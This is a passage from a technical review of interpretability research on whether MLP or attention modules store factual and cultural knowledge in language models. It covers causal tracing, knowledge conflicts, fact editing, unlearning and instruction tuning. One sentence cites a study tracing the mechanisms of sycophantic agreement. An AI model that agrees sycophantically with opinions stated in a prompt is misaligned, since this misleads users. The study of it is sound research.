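According to Geva and colleagues, attention heads in the upper layers usually select the answer. The last position uses the relation ("is owned by") to extract it from the enriched subject vector. Geva and colleagues observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions. They also found that the heads often encode links between subjects and answers in their weights. For example, a head might turn the vector for Beats Music into one that favours "Apple", even if "Apple" did not stand out in the original vector.

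This account agrees with the cultural results on one point. It predicts that enrichment happens in shallow to middle MLP layers, which is where culture-general neurons are mainly found. But it doesn't support a strict division in which MLPs store facts and attention only moves them. If a head's weights contain part of the link between Beats Music and Apple, attention does more than move a finished answer to the end of the prompt.

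### When the prompt contradicts a known fact

The other paper Yamamoto and colleagues cite, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), studies conflicts between facts stored in the model and facts stated in the prompt. It used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can continue with "Apple", which it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the first sentence. The stored answer won in only 4% of cases in GPT-2 small and 30% in Pythia-6.9B.

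To see which modules decide the contest, Ortu and colleagues measured how much each module's output at the last position directly favours the stated answer:

$$\Delta = \text{score added to "Google"} - \text{score added to "Apple"}$$

In nearly every layer of GPT-2 small, $\Delta$ was larger in magnitude for attention than for the MLP module. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) and found peaks of about 1.3 for attention and 0.7 for MLP modules.

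Both peaks are positive, so some MLP modules at the last position also favoured "Google". If MLP modules supplied only stored knowledge and attention supplied only information from the prompt, we would expect the MLP value to be negative. Perhaps the MLP modules were amplifying what attention had just copied. The measure also omits anything that helps both answers equally. A module that adds five to both "Apple" and "Google" gets a $\Delta$ of zero, although it may have been mainly responsible for recalling that a technology company belongs there.

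Two heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small provided about 70% of the support for the stored answer. They mainly attend to the answer stated in the prompt, such as "Google" for the iPhone, and lower its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and retrieving "Apple". Switching both heads off cut the share of stored answers from 4.1% to 0.7%. Multiplying their attention to the stated answer by five raised the share to 50%, and doing the same with three heads in Pythia had a similar result. These heads favour the stored fact by suppressing the stated answer, whichever part of the model supplied the fact.

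When a prompt contradicts a known fact, attention both copies the false statement and suppresses it. This supports the view that attention handles information in the prompt. The paper offers less support for the view that MLP modules recall facts, because Ortu and colleagues took that idea from earlier studies, including Meng and colleagues'. Ortu and colleagues did find that the first MLP layer roughly doubled the stored answer's score at the subject in the prompt's second sentence, from 0.9 to 1.93, which would fit with enrichment.

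Dotsinski and colleagues found that more than half of the GPT-2 prompts used for that evidence were about vehicles or electronics, and that their subjects often contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can get the company from such a name without recalling anything. On prompts about arts and entertainment, they found no strong signal for the stored answer at the subject.

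The pattern of a few decisive heads didn't carry over well to a newer model either. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the head that most promoted the stated answer, or boosting the two that most promoted the stored one, raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%. In GPT-2 small, Dotsinski and colleagues raised that share from 5% to 50% by changing only the prompt, replacing the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). Repeating a sentence word for word encourages the model to copy, and cultural benchmarks rarely contain such repetition.

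The roles of attention and MLP modules seem more distinct in models that process both images and text. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that attention favoured what an image showed, while MLP modules reinforced the model's prior knowledge. As in GPT-2, a small set of heads in the upper layers resolved the conflict between the two. The paper uses the same kind of projection onto output tokens as Ortu and colleagues, so it too measures only direct contributions.

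### Heads that recall and heads that read the prompt

Some attention heads may retrieve stored facts while others draw on the prompt. Jin and colleagues (2024), as described in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), identified "memory heads", which support answers learned in training, and "context heads", which support answers stated in the prompt.

There is strong evidence that some attention heads retrieve information from the prompt. *HeadMem* (2026) identifies heads that locate words from a question in a long text. On 20 test episodes with texts of about 32,000 tokens, masking 16 of a Llama model's 1,024 heads lowered its score from 82.5 to 54.4. Masking 64 of them lowered it to 7.1, compared with a median of 48.2 for random sets of 64. In Qwen2.5, masking 16 such heads lowered the score from 71.5 to 44.1, which was lower than the score with any of the 23 random sets masked.

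Reading information from the prompt probably involves more than one function, too. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy tokens from the prompt from heads that control how much attention the model gives to the relevant passage. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the top 20 heads of each kind had only five in common.

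*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a finding by Li and colleagues (2025) that memory and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The labels may therefore describe what a head does in a certain kind of prompt rather than a fixed function. For example, the heads that resist copying in GPT-2 small would count as memory heads because they support the stored answer, although they work by reading the prompt.

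Conflicts between two stored facts avoid this difficulty, since neither answer is in the prompt. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied such conflicts and found that the attention heads that contributed most were mainly in the last layers. In Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B, some were in the first layer, but the method is less reliable that early. Attention thus seems to affect the choice between stored answers. The heads that link Holi with India also affected recall when the prompt contained no false statement.

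To show that an attention head is specialised for recall, researchers would have to mask it and find that the model can no longer recall certain facts but can still find them in a passage. Masking a head specialised for reading should leave the model able to recall the facts but unable to find them in the passage.

### Differences between models

Most work on recall used GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main tests on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each model, they took 100 facts that it completed correctly and looked at the last token of the subject.

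They began with causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs had a large effect, consistent with Meng and colleagues' findings. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

Next, they restored the vector at the subject but kept one module's output at its corrupted value. For each kind of module, they chose the layer where the effects were most concentrated. The table below shows what share of the recovery this removed.

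| Model | Attention held | MLP held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, MLP modules matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two where restoring attention had helped a lot. Choe and colleagues think information can get around a blocked attention module, so they put more trust in a third test. They zeroed the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers at the subject and measured what share of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing early MLP modules reduced this share substantially. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, zeroing early attention modules also reduced it substantially.

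Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers. All three tests also fit another explanation, in which the MLP modules hold the facts but need early attention to supply information for recall. An MLP module at "Needle" has access to the previous word, "Space", only if attention brings that information over. Restoring attention would supply the missing word, and zeroing attention would withhold it. If the researchers had already restored the whole vector, it would contain the word, so holding attention to its corrupted output would do little harm to recall.

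Choe and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the causal tracing with one-token subjects, whose names don't need to be assembled. Early attention remained important in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. This weakens the name-assembly explanation, but attention can also copy a token's own identity forward, and later MLP modules could use that copy to recall the fact. This preparatory role would also fit Venkatesh's results for the first layer of the same Qwen2.5-1.5B model.

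A model's family is only a rough guide to whether it relies on early attention to recall facts. Zeroing early attention also clearly reduced recall in Llama-3.2-3B, early attention contributed in GPT-2 Large, and a 7B DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues considered the width of the MLP modules, the number of heads, grouped-query attention and vocabulary size as possible causes, but none explained the differences. For example, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both use grouped-query attention but gave different results.

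This matters for the cultural study because Yamamoto and colleagues masked MLP and attention neurons separately only in gemma-3-12b-it, and Choe and colleagues tested no Gemma model. The closest evidence comes from *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which reproduces causal tracing in Gemma-2-2B. The effects of holding MLP modules and holding attention modules differed most in layers 3 to 10, and the researchers chose the MLP modules in those layers for editing facts. This suggests that early to middle MLP modules are important for recall in a related model. However, the same kind of test barely detected a role for attention in Qwen, so it can't rule out a role for early attention in Gemma.

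The larger risk is applying Gemma's thresholds to Qwen3-14B. If Qwen3 resembles Qwen2.5, the low threshold for attention could leave out early attention neurons that matter for recall. The neurons in the mask, most of them in the MLP modules, were important, since the model lost most of its above-chance accuracy on BLEnD without them. But a separate attention mask might do more harm in Qwen3-14B than it did in Gemma.

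### Removing several layers' modules at once

A more recent comparison used instruction-tuned models and quiz questions, which brings it closer to the cultural study. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, took questions from TriviaQA that a model already answered correctly, then zeroed all the MLP outputs or all the attention outputs in seven consecutive layers. They measured the loss as

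$$\log P_{\text{original}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{ablated}}(\text{answer})$$

averaged over the tokens of the answer. The loss was 9.59 for MLP modules and 3.86 for attention. With natural logarithms, the first figure means that the probability of a typical answer token fell by a factor of about 15,000, and the second means a factor of about 47. Both kinds of ablation harmed factual words much more than function words such as "the", so attention's effect was not just general damage.

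Zeroing both kinds of module in the same layers gave a loss of 8.44, less than the 9.59 from zeroing the MLP modules alone. If the 9.59 measured only lost knowledge, we would expect zeroing both to give at least as large a loss. Zeroing both is the same as skipping the seven layers, which leaves the residual stream unchanged. Zeroing only the MLP modules leaves attention running without the MLP outputs it normally receives, and it may then add misleading information. Some of the 9.59 is therefore probably disruption rather than lost facts, and the true difference between the MLP and attention modules may be smaller than the measured one.

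Ryu and colleagues also searched Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B only from layer 8 upwards, because they expected earlier layers to deal mainly with general features of language. This range leaves out most of the early layers in which Choe and colleagues found attention to be important in Qwen. Ryu and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that MLP modules matter more than attention in the middle and upper layers, but little evidence about the earliest ones.

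### A weight matrix as an associative memory

The experiments leave open whether attention only delivers facts or also stores them. Associative memory is one way it could store them. Suppose a model needs to turn each of $F$ key vectors $k_j$, which stand for subjects, into a value vector $v_j$, which stands for the answer. One can store all the pairs in a single matrix by adding up their products:

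$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{F} v_j k_j^\top$$

If all keys have length one, multiplying the matrix by the key $k_i$ gives

$$W k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_i)$$

The first term is the right answer. The second is cross-talk from the other facts, which vanishes if the keys are all at right angles. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such keys, but keys that are nearly at right angles also work. For random vectors of length one, the cross-talk in a wrong answer's score is typically about $\sqrt{F}/d$. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, that is 0.1, compared with a score of about 1 for the right answer. The highest of 10,000 wrong scores would usually be only about 0.4. The matrix can therefore store many more facts than it has dimensions, and the limit grows roughly with the number of weights, $d^2$.

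Meng and colleagues used this idea to edit facts. They treated the last matrix of an MLP module as an associative memory, with the neurons' activations as the key. To insert a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$, they changed the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how the module's usual keys are distributed. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and $C^{-1}$ keeps the change to other facts small.

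An attention head contains a matrix that can work in the same way. If a head gives nearly all its attention to position $p$, its output is approximately

$$W_O W_V h_p$$

The product $W_O W_V$ turns the vector at "UK" into the vector the head adds at other positions, and it could be a sum of stored pairs just like $W$. Nichani and colleagues (2024) therefore treat both attention value matrices and MLP modules as possible stores of facts. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) uses a two-layer transformer with only attention layers to study factual recall, such as the link from China and "capital" to Beijing, and copying from the prompt. Any facts such a model learns must be in its attention weights or in the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back.

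A value matrix has limitations that a gated MLP module lacks. In gemma-3-12b-it, each head passes its input through 256 value neurons, so its output can vary in at most 256 directions. The matrix is also linear. If it receives a vector that combines "UK" and "snack", it can only add its output for "UK", such as foods common in Britain, to its output for "snack", such as foods people eat between meals. An answer that fits both will get a high score, which is often good enough. But the matrix can't store an exception that holds only for the pair, whereas a gated MLP module can, because a gate neuron may open only when both are present. Attention can partly make up for this if a head reads "UK" only when the question is about snacks.

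### How many facts the weights can hold

Any way of storing facts needs a minimum number of weights. If each of $F$ facts has one of $V$ possible answers, a model must store about $F \log_2 V$ bits. For example, 1,000 facts with 1,024 possible answers need 10,000 bits. With a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as $F \log V$. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which trained language models store facts at about this optimal rate.

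Dugan and colleagues set out to explain how MLP modules could store facts. They calculated weights that would store a given list of facts, rather than training a module to do so. The first part of their construction turns each key into a compressed version of its answer, and a linear layer then expands it. The construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than an earlier one by Nichani and colleagues, and the number of weights grew with the number of facts in the same way as in trained modules.

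They also found a trade-off. The more tightly a module packs its facts, the harder it is for the rest of a transformer to use them. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, traced this to the margin, the difference between the score of the right answer and that of a wrong one. For a gated module with $m$ neurons and vectors of size $d$, they showed that under idealised conditions the smallest margin is at least

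$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The second term is the cross-talk again. Because $md$ is proportional to the number of weights, a module of twice the size can hold nearly twice as many facts with the same margin.

An MLP module stores a fact once the fact's margin is positive, but a transformer needs a larger margin to recall it reliably, because attention has to find the subject among other words and passes on a slightly inexact version of it. Garcia and colleagues tested this with sequences that placed one key among meaningless tokens. They trained a block with only attention, froze it and inserted an MLP module that already stored the facts. With a narrow module, the block often gave wrong answers even though the module stored every fact. Its accuracy matched the module's only once the margins were well above zero.

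This suggests another explanation for the effect of the attention mask in the cultural study. Masking attention neurons could distort the vectors that reach the MLP modules, so that the model would first fail to recall the facts with the narrowest margins. Cultural scores would then fall even though every stored fact was intact. Scores could also fall if attention stored some of the facts itself, so the size of the fall doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

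We can't work out where the facts are from storage capacity, either. BLEnD's templates cover at most 8,000 facts (500 × 16). At 20 bits each, enough to pick one answer out of a million, they would take 160,000 bits. A single value matrix in gemma-3-12b-it has about 980,000 weights (3,840 × 256). Even at one bit per weight, one attention head could store the whole benchmark, and so could a small part of one MLP module.

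Garcia and colleagues also proved that, under a mild condition, one can rewrite any MLP module exactly as an associative memory over a set of its own inputs and outputs. This holds whatever the module learned to do, even if that has nothing to do with facts, so the rewriting is not evidence that a module stores knowledge about the world.

The constructions show most clearly how a transformer would behave if its facts were stored in the MLP module. Dugan and colleagues replaced the whole MLP module of a one-layer transformer with another that stored different facts. The model then gave the new answers accurately, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. But they had put the original facts in that module themselves. Training on ordinary text can spread a fact over MLP and attention weights in many layers, so replacing one module might not remove a real model's knowledge of British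 snacks.

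## Training only selected modules

Training offers another test of where a model's cultural knowledge is stored. If certain modules hold that knowledge, training them on an unrelated task should damage it more than training other modules would, because the training changes weights without regard to the facts stored in them. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this with gemma-3-12b-it, partly to find out how developers could train a model on a new task without damaging its cultural knowledge.

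Suppose training moves each weight $\theta_j$ in a chosen set $S$ by a small amount $\Delta\theta_j$. If $L$ measures the model's error on cultural questions, it changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_{j \in S} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\Delta\theta_j$$

The sum can be large only if the cultural answers are sensitive to the weights in $S$. They are sensitive to weights that store cultural facts, but also to weights that trigger recall or help the model read the question. The attribution score also measures sensitivity, so modules with many culture-general neurons should be vulnerable to damage from training, whatever those neurons do. Such damage would confirm that cultural answers depend on these modules, as masking did, but it would not show that the modules store the facts.

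### The experiment and its results

Yamamoto and colleagues trained the model on either QNLI or MRPC, the two control tasks that require only reading, and updated about 10% of its parameters. They chose these parameters in two ways:

- *Culture-rich modules.* These were the MLP modules of layers 7 and 9 to 14, the seven modules with the most culture-general neurons.
- *Culture-free modules.* The researchers drew these at random from the modules with no culture-general neurons. Most were attention modules, from layers 0, 2 and 8 and from layer 27 upwards, but the set also included deep MLP modules such as those in layers 41 and 43.

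Training lasted 600 steps of 16 examples each, and the researchers tested the model every 200 steps. They repeated the experiment at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights:

| Learning rate | BLEnD and CulturalBench, culture-rich modules trained | BLEnD and CulturalBench, culture-free modules trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Almost no loss | Almost no loss |
| 0.00003 | Scores fell | Little change |
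| 0.00005 | Scores fell early in training | Scores fell later in training |

At the middle learning rate, the model improved on its training task no matter which modules the researchers trained, but it lost cultural accuracy only when they trained the culture-rich ones. This matches the prediction and supports the advice to train other modules.

The results at the other two learning rates limit what one can conclude. With AdamW, the training algorithm used here, a weight moves by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. The rate decreased linearly during training, so a weight could move by about 0.003 in total at the lowest rate and 0.015 at the highest. Small changes to the culture-rich modules did almost no harm, and large changes to the culture-free modules did some. At the highest rate, training the culture-rich modules on QNLI did not improve performance on QNLI, so the early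 cultural loss in that run may be part of more general damage.

Yamamoto and colleagues reported these runs only for BLEnD, CulturalBench and the two reading tasks, so the loss may again not be specific to culture. The model may even have lost some accuracy without losing any knowledge. It has to answer QNLI and MRPC prompts with 0 or 1 and cultural benchmark prompts with a letter, so training could have disturbed how it turns a chosen option into a reply.

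### Module type and depth

The two sets of modules differ in both type and depth:

| | Layers 7 to 14 | Layers 27 to 47 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP modules | All of the culture-rich set | A few of the culture-free set |
| Attention modules | Only layer 8, in the culture-free set | Most of the culture-free set |

The cultural loss could have occurred because the culture-rich modules are MLP modules or because they are in early layers. A change in layer 10 alters the input to 37 later layers, while a change in layer 45 alters the input to only two. The culture-free set also includes MLP modules, which are much larger than attention modules in this model, at about 177 million weights each compared with 47 million. The MLP modules of layers 41 and 43 alone account for about 30% of the weights in that set.

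The evidence lacks a comparison between MLP and attention modules at the same depth. The eight attention modules in layers 7 to 14 have about 378 million weights, roughly as many as two MLP modules. Researchers could train those eight in one run and two of the culture-rich MLP modules in another, then compare the cultural losses when both runs have improved QNLI equally. If training the MLP modules still caused the larger loss, depth could not explain the difference. Training two deep MLP modules would then show how much depth matters among MLP modules. Several random draws of modules would also help, because the culture-free set was a single draw.

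### Whether the location of a fact tells us where to edit it

Finding where a model stores a fact might seem to settle which weights to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption for causal tracing. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and measured how much restoring the MLP outputs around each layer helped the model recall each fact. They then edited the MLP module in one layer at a time to insert a false answer, using ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues had developed. Their measure of success was

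$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{false answer}) - P_{\text{original}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(\text{false answer})}$$

Edits to layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had linked to that layer (a correlation of −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

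Those two percentages make the case against tracing look stronger than it is. Average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation comes from the last layer's failures, and tracing had little left to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. If so, an edit in one layer can override what another layer adds to the residual stream.

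Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem in attention. They chose 16 of a model's 1,024 heads because a classifier could tell true from false answers by their activity. A simple intervention on these heads made the model more truthful, while the same intervention on random heads had much less effect. But when they searched for the best possible edit, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones. For five of 24 randomly drawn heads, editing that head alone matched the effect of fine-tuning across all the heads.

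Training a model to override an answer can succeed by changing weights in many different places, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited weights held the original knowledge. This objection applies less to the cultural experiment, which trained on QNLI and did not aim to change cultural answers. The side effects of that training are better evidence of which modules the cultural answers depend on.

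### Facts in known weights

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about where facts are stored by training new facts into chosen weights. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two instruction-tuned models facts about invented authors while updating only a random 10% of the MLP value vectors. They then tried to remove the facts by training either those vectors or a different random 10%. With four removal methods, training the original vectors did not significantly improve the balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping others.

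Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about localization in *LACUNA*. They trained models on personal details of invented people and confined each group of people to its own random 5% of the eligible weights, across both MLP and attention modules. Removing a group's details by changing only that group's weights worked about as well as the best existing method and did less harm to the model's other abilities. They then trained the models on other people's details to see whether the removed ones would return. Fewer email addresses resurfaced after this targeted removal than after any existing method, but for numerical details the best existing method was equally resistant.

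Both results can hold. Lee and colleagues did not try to restore the facts with further training, so some facts that seemed gone may only have been suppressed by other weights. Boglioni and colleagues mainly compared different removal methods, rather than one method applied to the right and wrong weights, so location may not account for the whole advantage.

A similar recovery test would improve the cultural experiment. After QNLI training has lowered the BLEnD score, researchers could briefly train the model on questions about some countries and test it on the others. If scores on the other countries recovered quickly, this would suggest that the facts had survived and that QNLI training had disrupted access to them.

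The choice of localization method may also matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue that understanding a model's mechanisms can make edits more precise, and they favour editing the MLP modules that look up facts. Their tests include attempts to make the model relearn the original answers, so they measure whether an edit lasts as well as whether it works at first.

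Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, offer a reason why localization might work better for knowledge than for skills. They identified the components that mattered most for a task, trained only those, and compared the result with training a random set that had the same number of components and the same mix of attention and MLP. On arithmetic, the identified components had no substantial advantage. In two tests of forgetting, the results were as follows:

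| What the model should forget | Components trained | Forgotten | Accuracy on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | Identified | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Biological knowledge | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| A copying skill | Identified | 95.5% | 36.7% |
| A copying skill | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the slightly larger advantage for biology to the stability of MLP modules. The components that matter for knowledge are mostly in MLP modules and change little during training, whereas attention components change roles, so an earlier map of them becomes outdated. The differences in the table are small, though. For the cultural experiment, their design is more useful than their results because it includes a random set with the same mix of module types, the kind of control that Yamamoto and colleagues lacked.

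### What instruction tuning changes

Yamamoto and colleagues masked neurons in instruction-tuned models, while much of the evidence on factual recall comes from base models. Combining these findings is safe only if instruction tuning leaves stored knowledge in roughly the same place.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They patched one internal vector at a time from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and measured how far the model's output moved towards "TRUE". This gave a map of which layers and tokens affected the output. The maps for the base and instruction-tuned Llama had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements.

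These correlations probably overstate the similarity. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so the two versions agreed automatically at many unimportant positions. On some sets, individual values still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a second test also points to continuity, because vectors from the base model almost always worked when inserted into the tuned model. Vectors from the tuned model often failed in the base model, so tuning seems to keep the old representations and add new ones. Because the vectors came from the residual stream, neither test separates MLP modules from attention.

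Some separate evidence about attention comes from *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which compares the heads that retrieve answers in Llama-3.1-8B with those that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. Tuning left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged but strengthened the components that carry the opinion. This agrees with the finding that the heads linking Holi with India already work in base models and have a larger effect after tuning.

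Chen and colleagues measured how the causal effect of each connection between components changed as they fine-tuned base models on single tasks. The total change was larger for attention than for MLP modules. Part of this gap may come from the measure, since a sum grows with the number of connections and attention has more components. However, MLP circuits were also more consistent between different samples of the same task, and that measure doesn't depend on such a sum. If instruction tuning has similar effects, it should disturb MLP knowledge less than attention skills, but training on one narrow task is a poor substitute for the broad mixture that developers use.

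### Lost facts in Gemma 3

Two of the models in the cultural study seem to recall much less after tuning. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes, and accepted answers within 5% of the correct figure. They sampled several answers to each question and scored the most frequent one. They also gave the tuned models the same unfinished sentences as the base models, to check whether the chat format caused any loss.

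| Model | Base, unfinished sentence | Tuned, chat | Tuned, unfinished sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b | 72% | 37% | 32% |
| gemma-3-27b | 88% | 59% | 58% |
| gemma-2-27b | 72% | 64% | 64% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% |

The format explains little of the gap in the Gemma 3 models. In gemma-3-12b, the share of places for which at least one sample included the right area also fell, from 84% to 47%. Khalil and Mourad conclude that tuning made the Gemma 3 models forget facts. But a model can fail to produce a fact that is still in its weights, as happened with the removed email addresses that later resurfaced. The much smaller losses in the other two families suggest that how a model is instruction-tuned matters more than whether it is.

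The loss also depends on the kind of fact. In a larger test with gemma-3-27b, the base model scored 0.82 on areas and 0.96 on which countries share a border, while the tuned model scored 0.62 and 0.95. The loss for common snacks and holidays may be closer to the loss for borders than to the loss for exact areas. If it isn't, masking gemma-3-12b-it revealed only where the model stores the cultural knowledge it can still express. Such losses could also have contributed to the failed replication of the CAPE search in the tuned model.

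Swapping weights between the base and tuned versions of gemma-3-12b could show which modules are responsible. The two versions have the same architecture, so researchers could put the base model's MLP weights into the tuned model and, in a separate run, its attention weights. If only the MLP swap restored the lost areas, tuning probably disrupted recall in the MLP modules. If neither swap did, the cause might involve both kinds of module, or the base and tuned weights might no longer work together. Repeating the swaps on BLEnD would test cultural knowledge directly.
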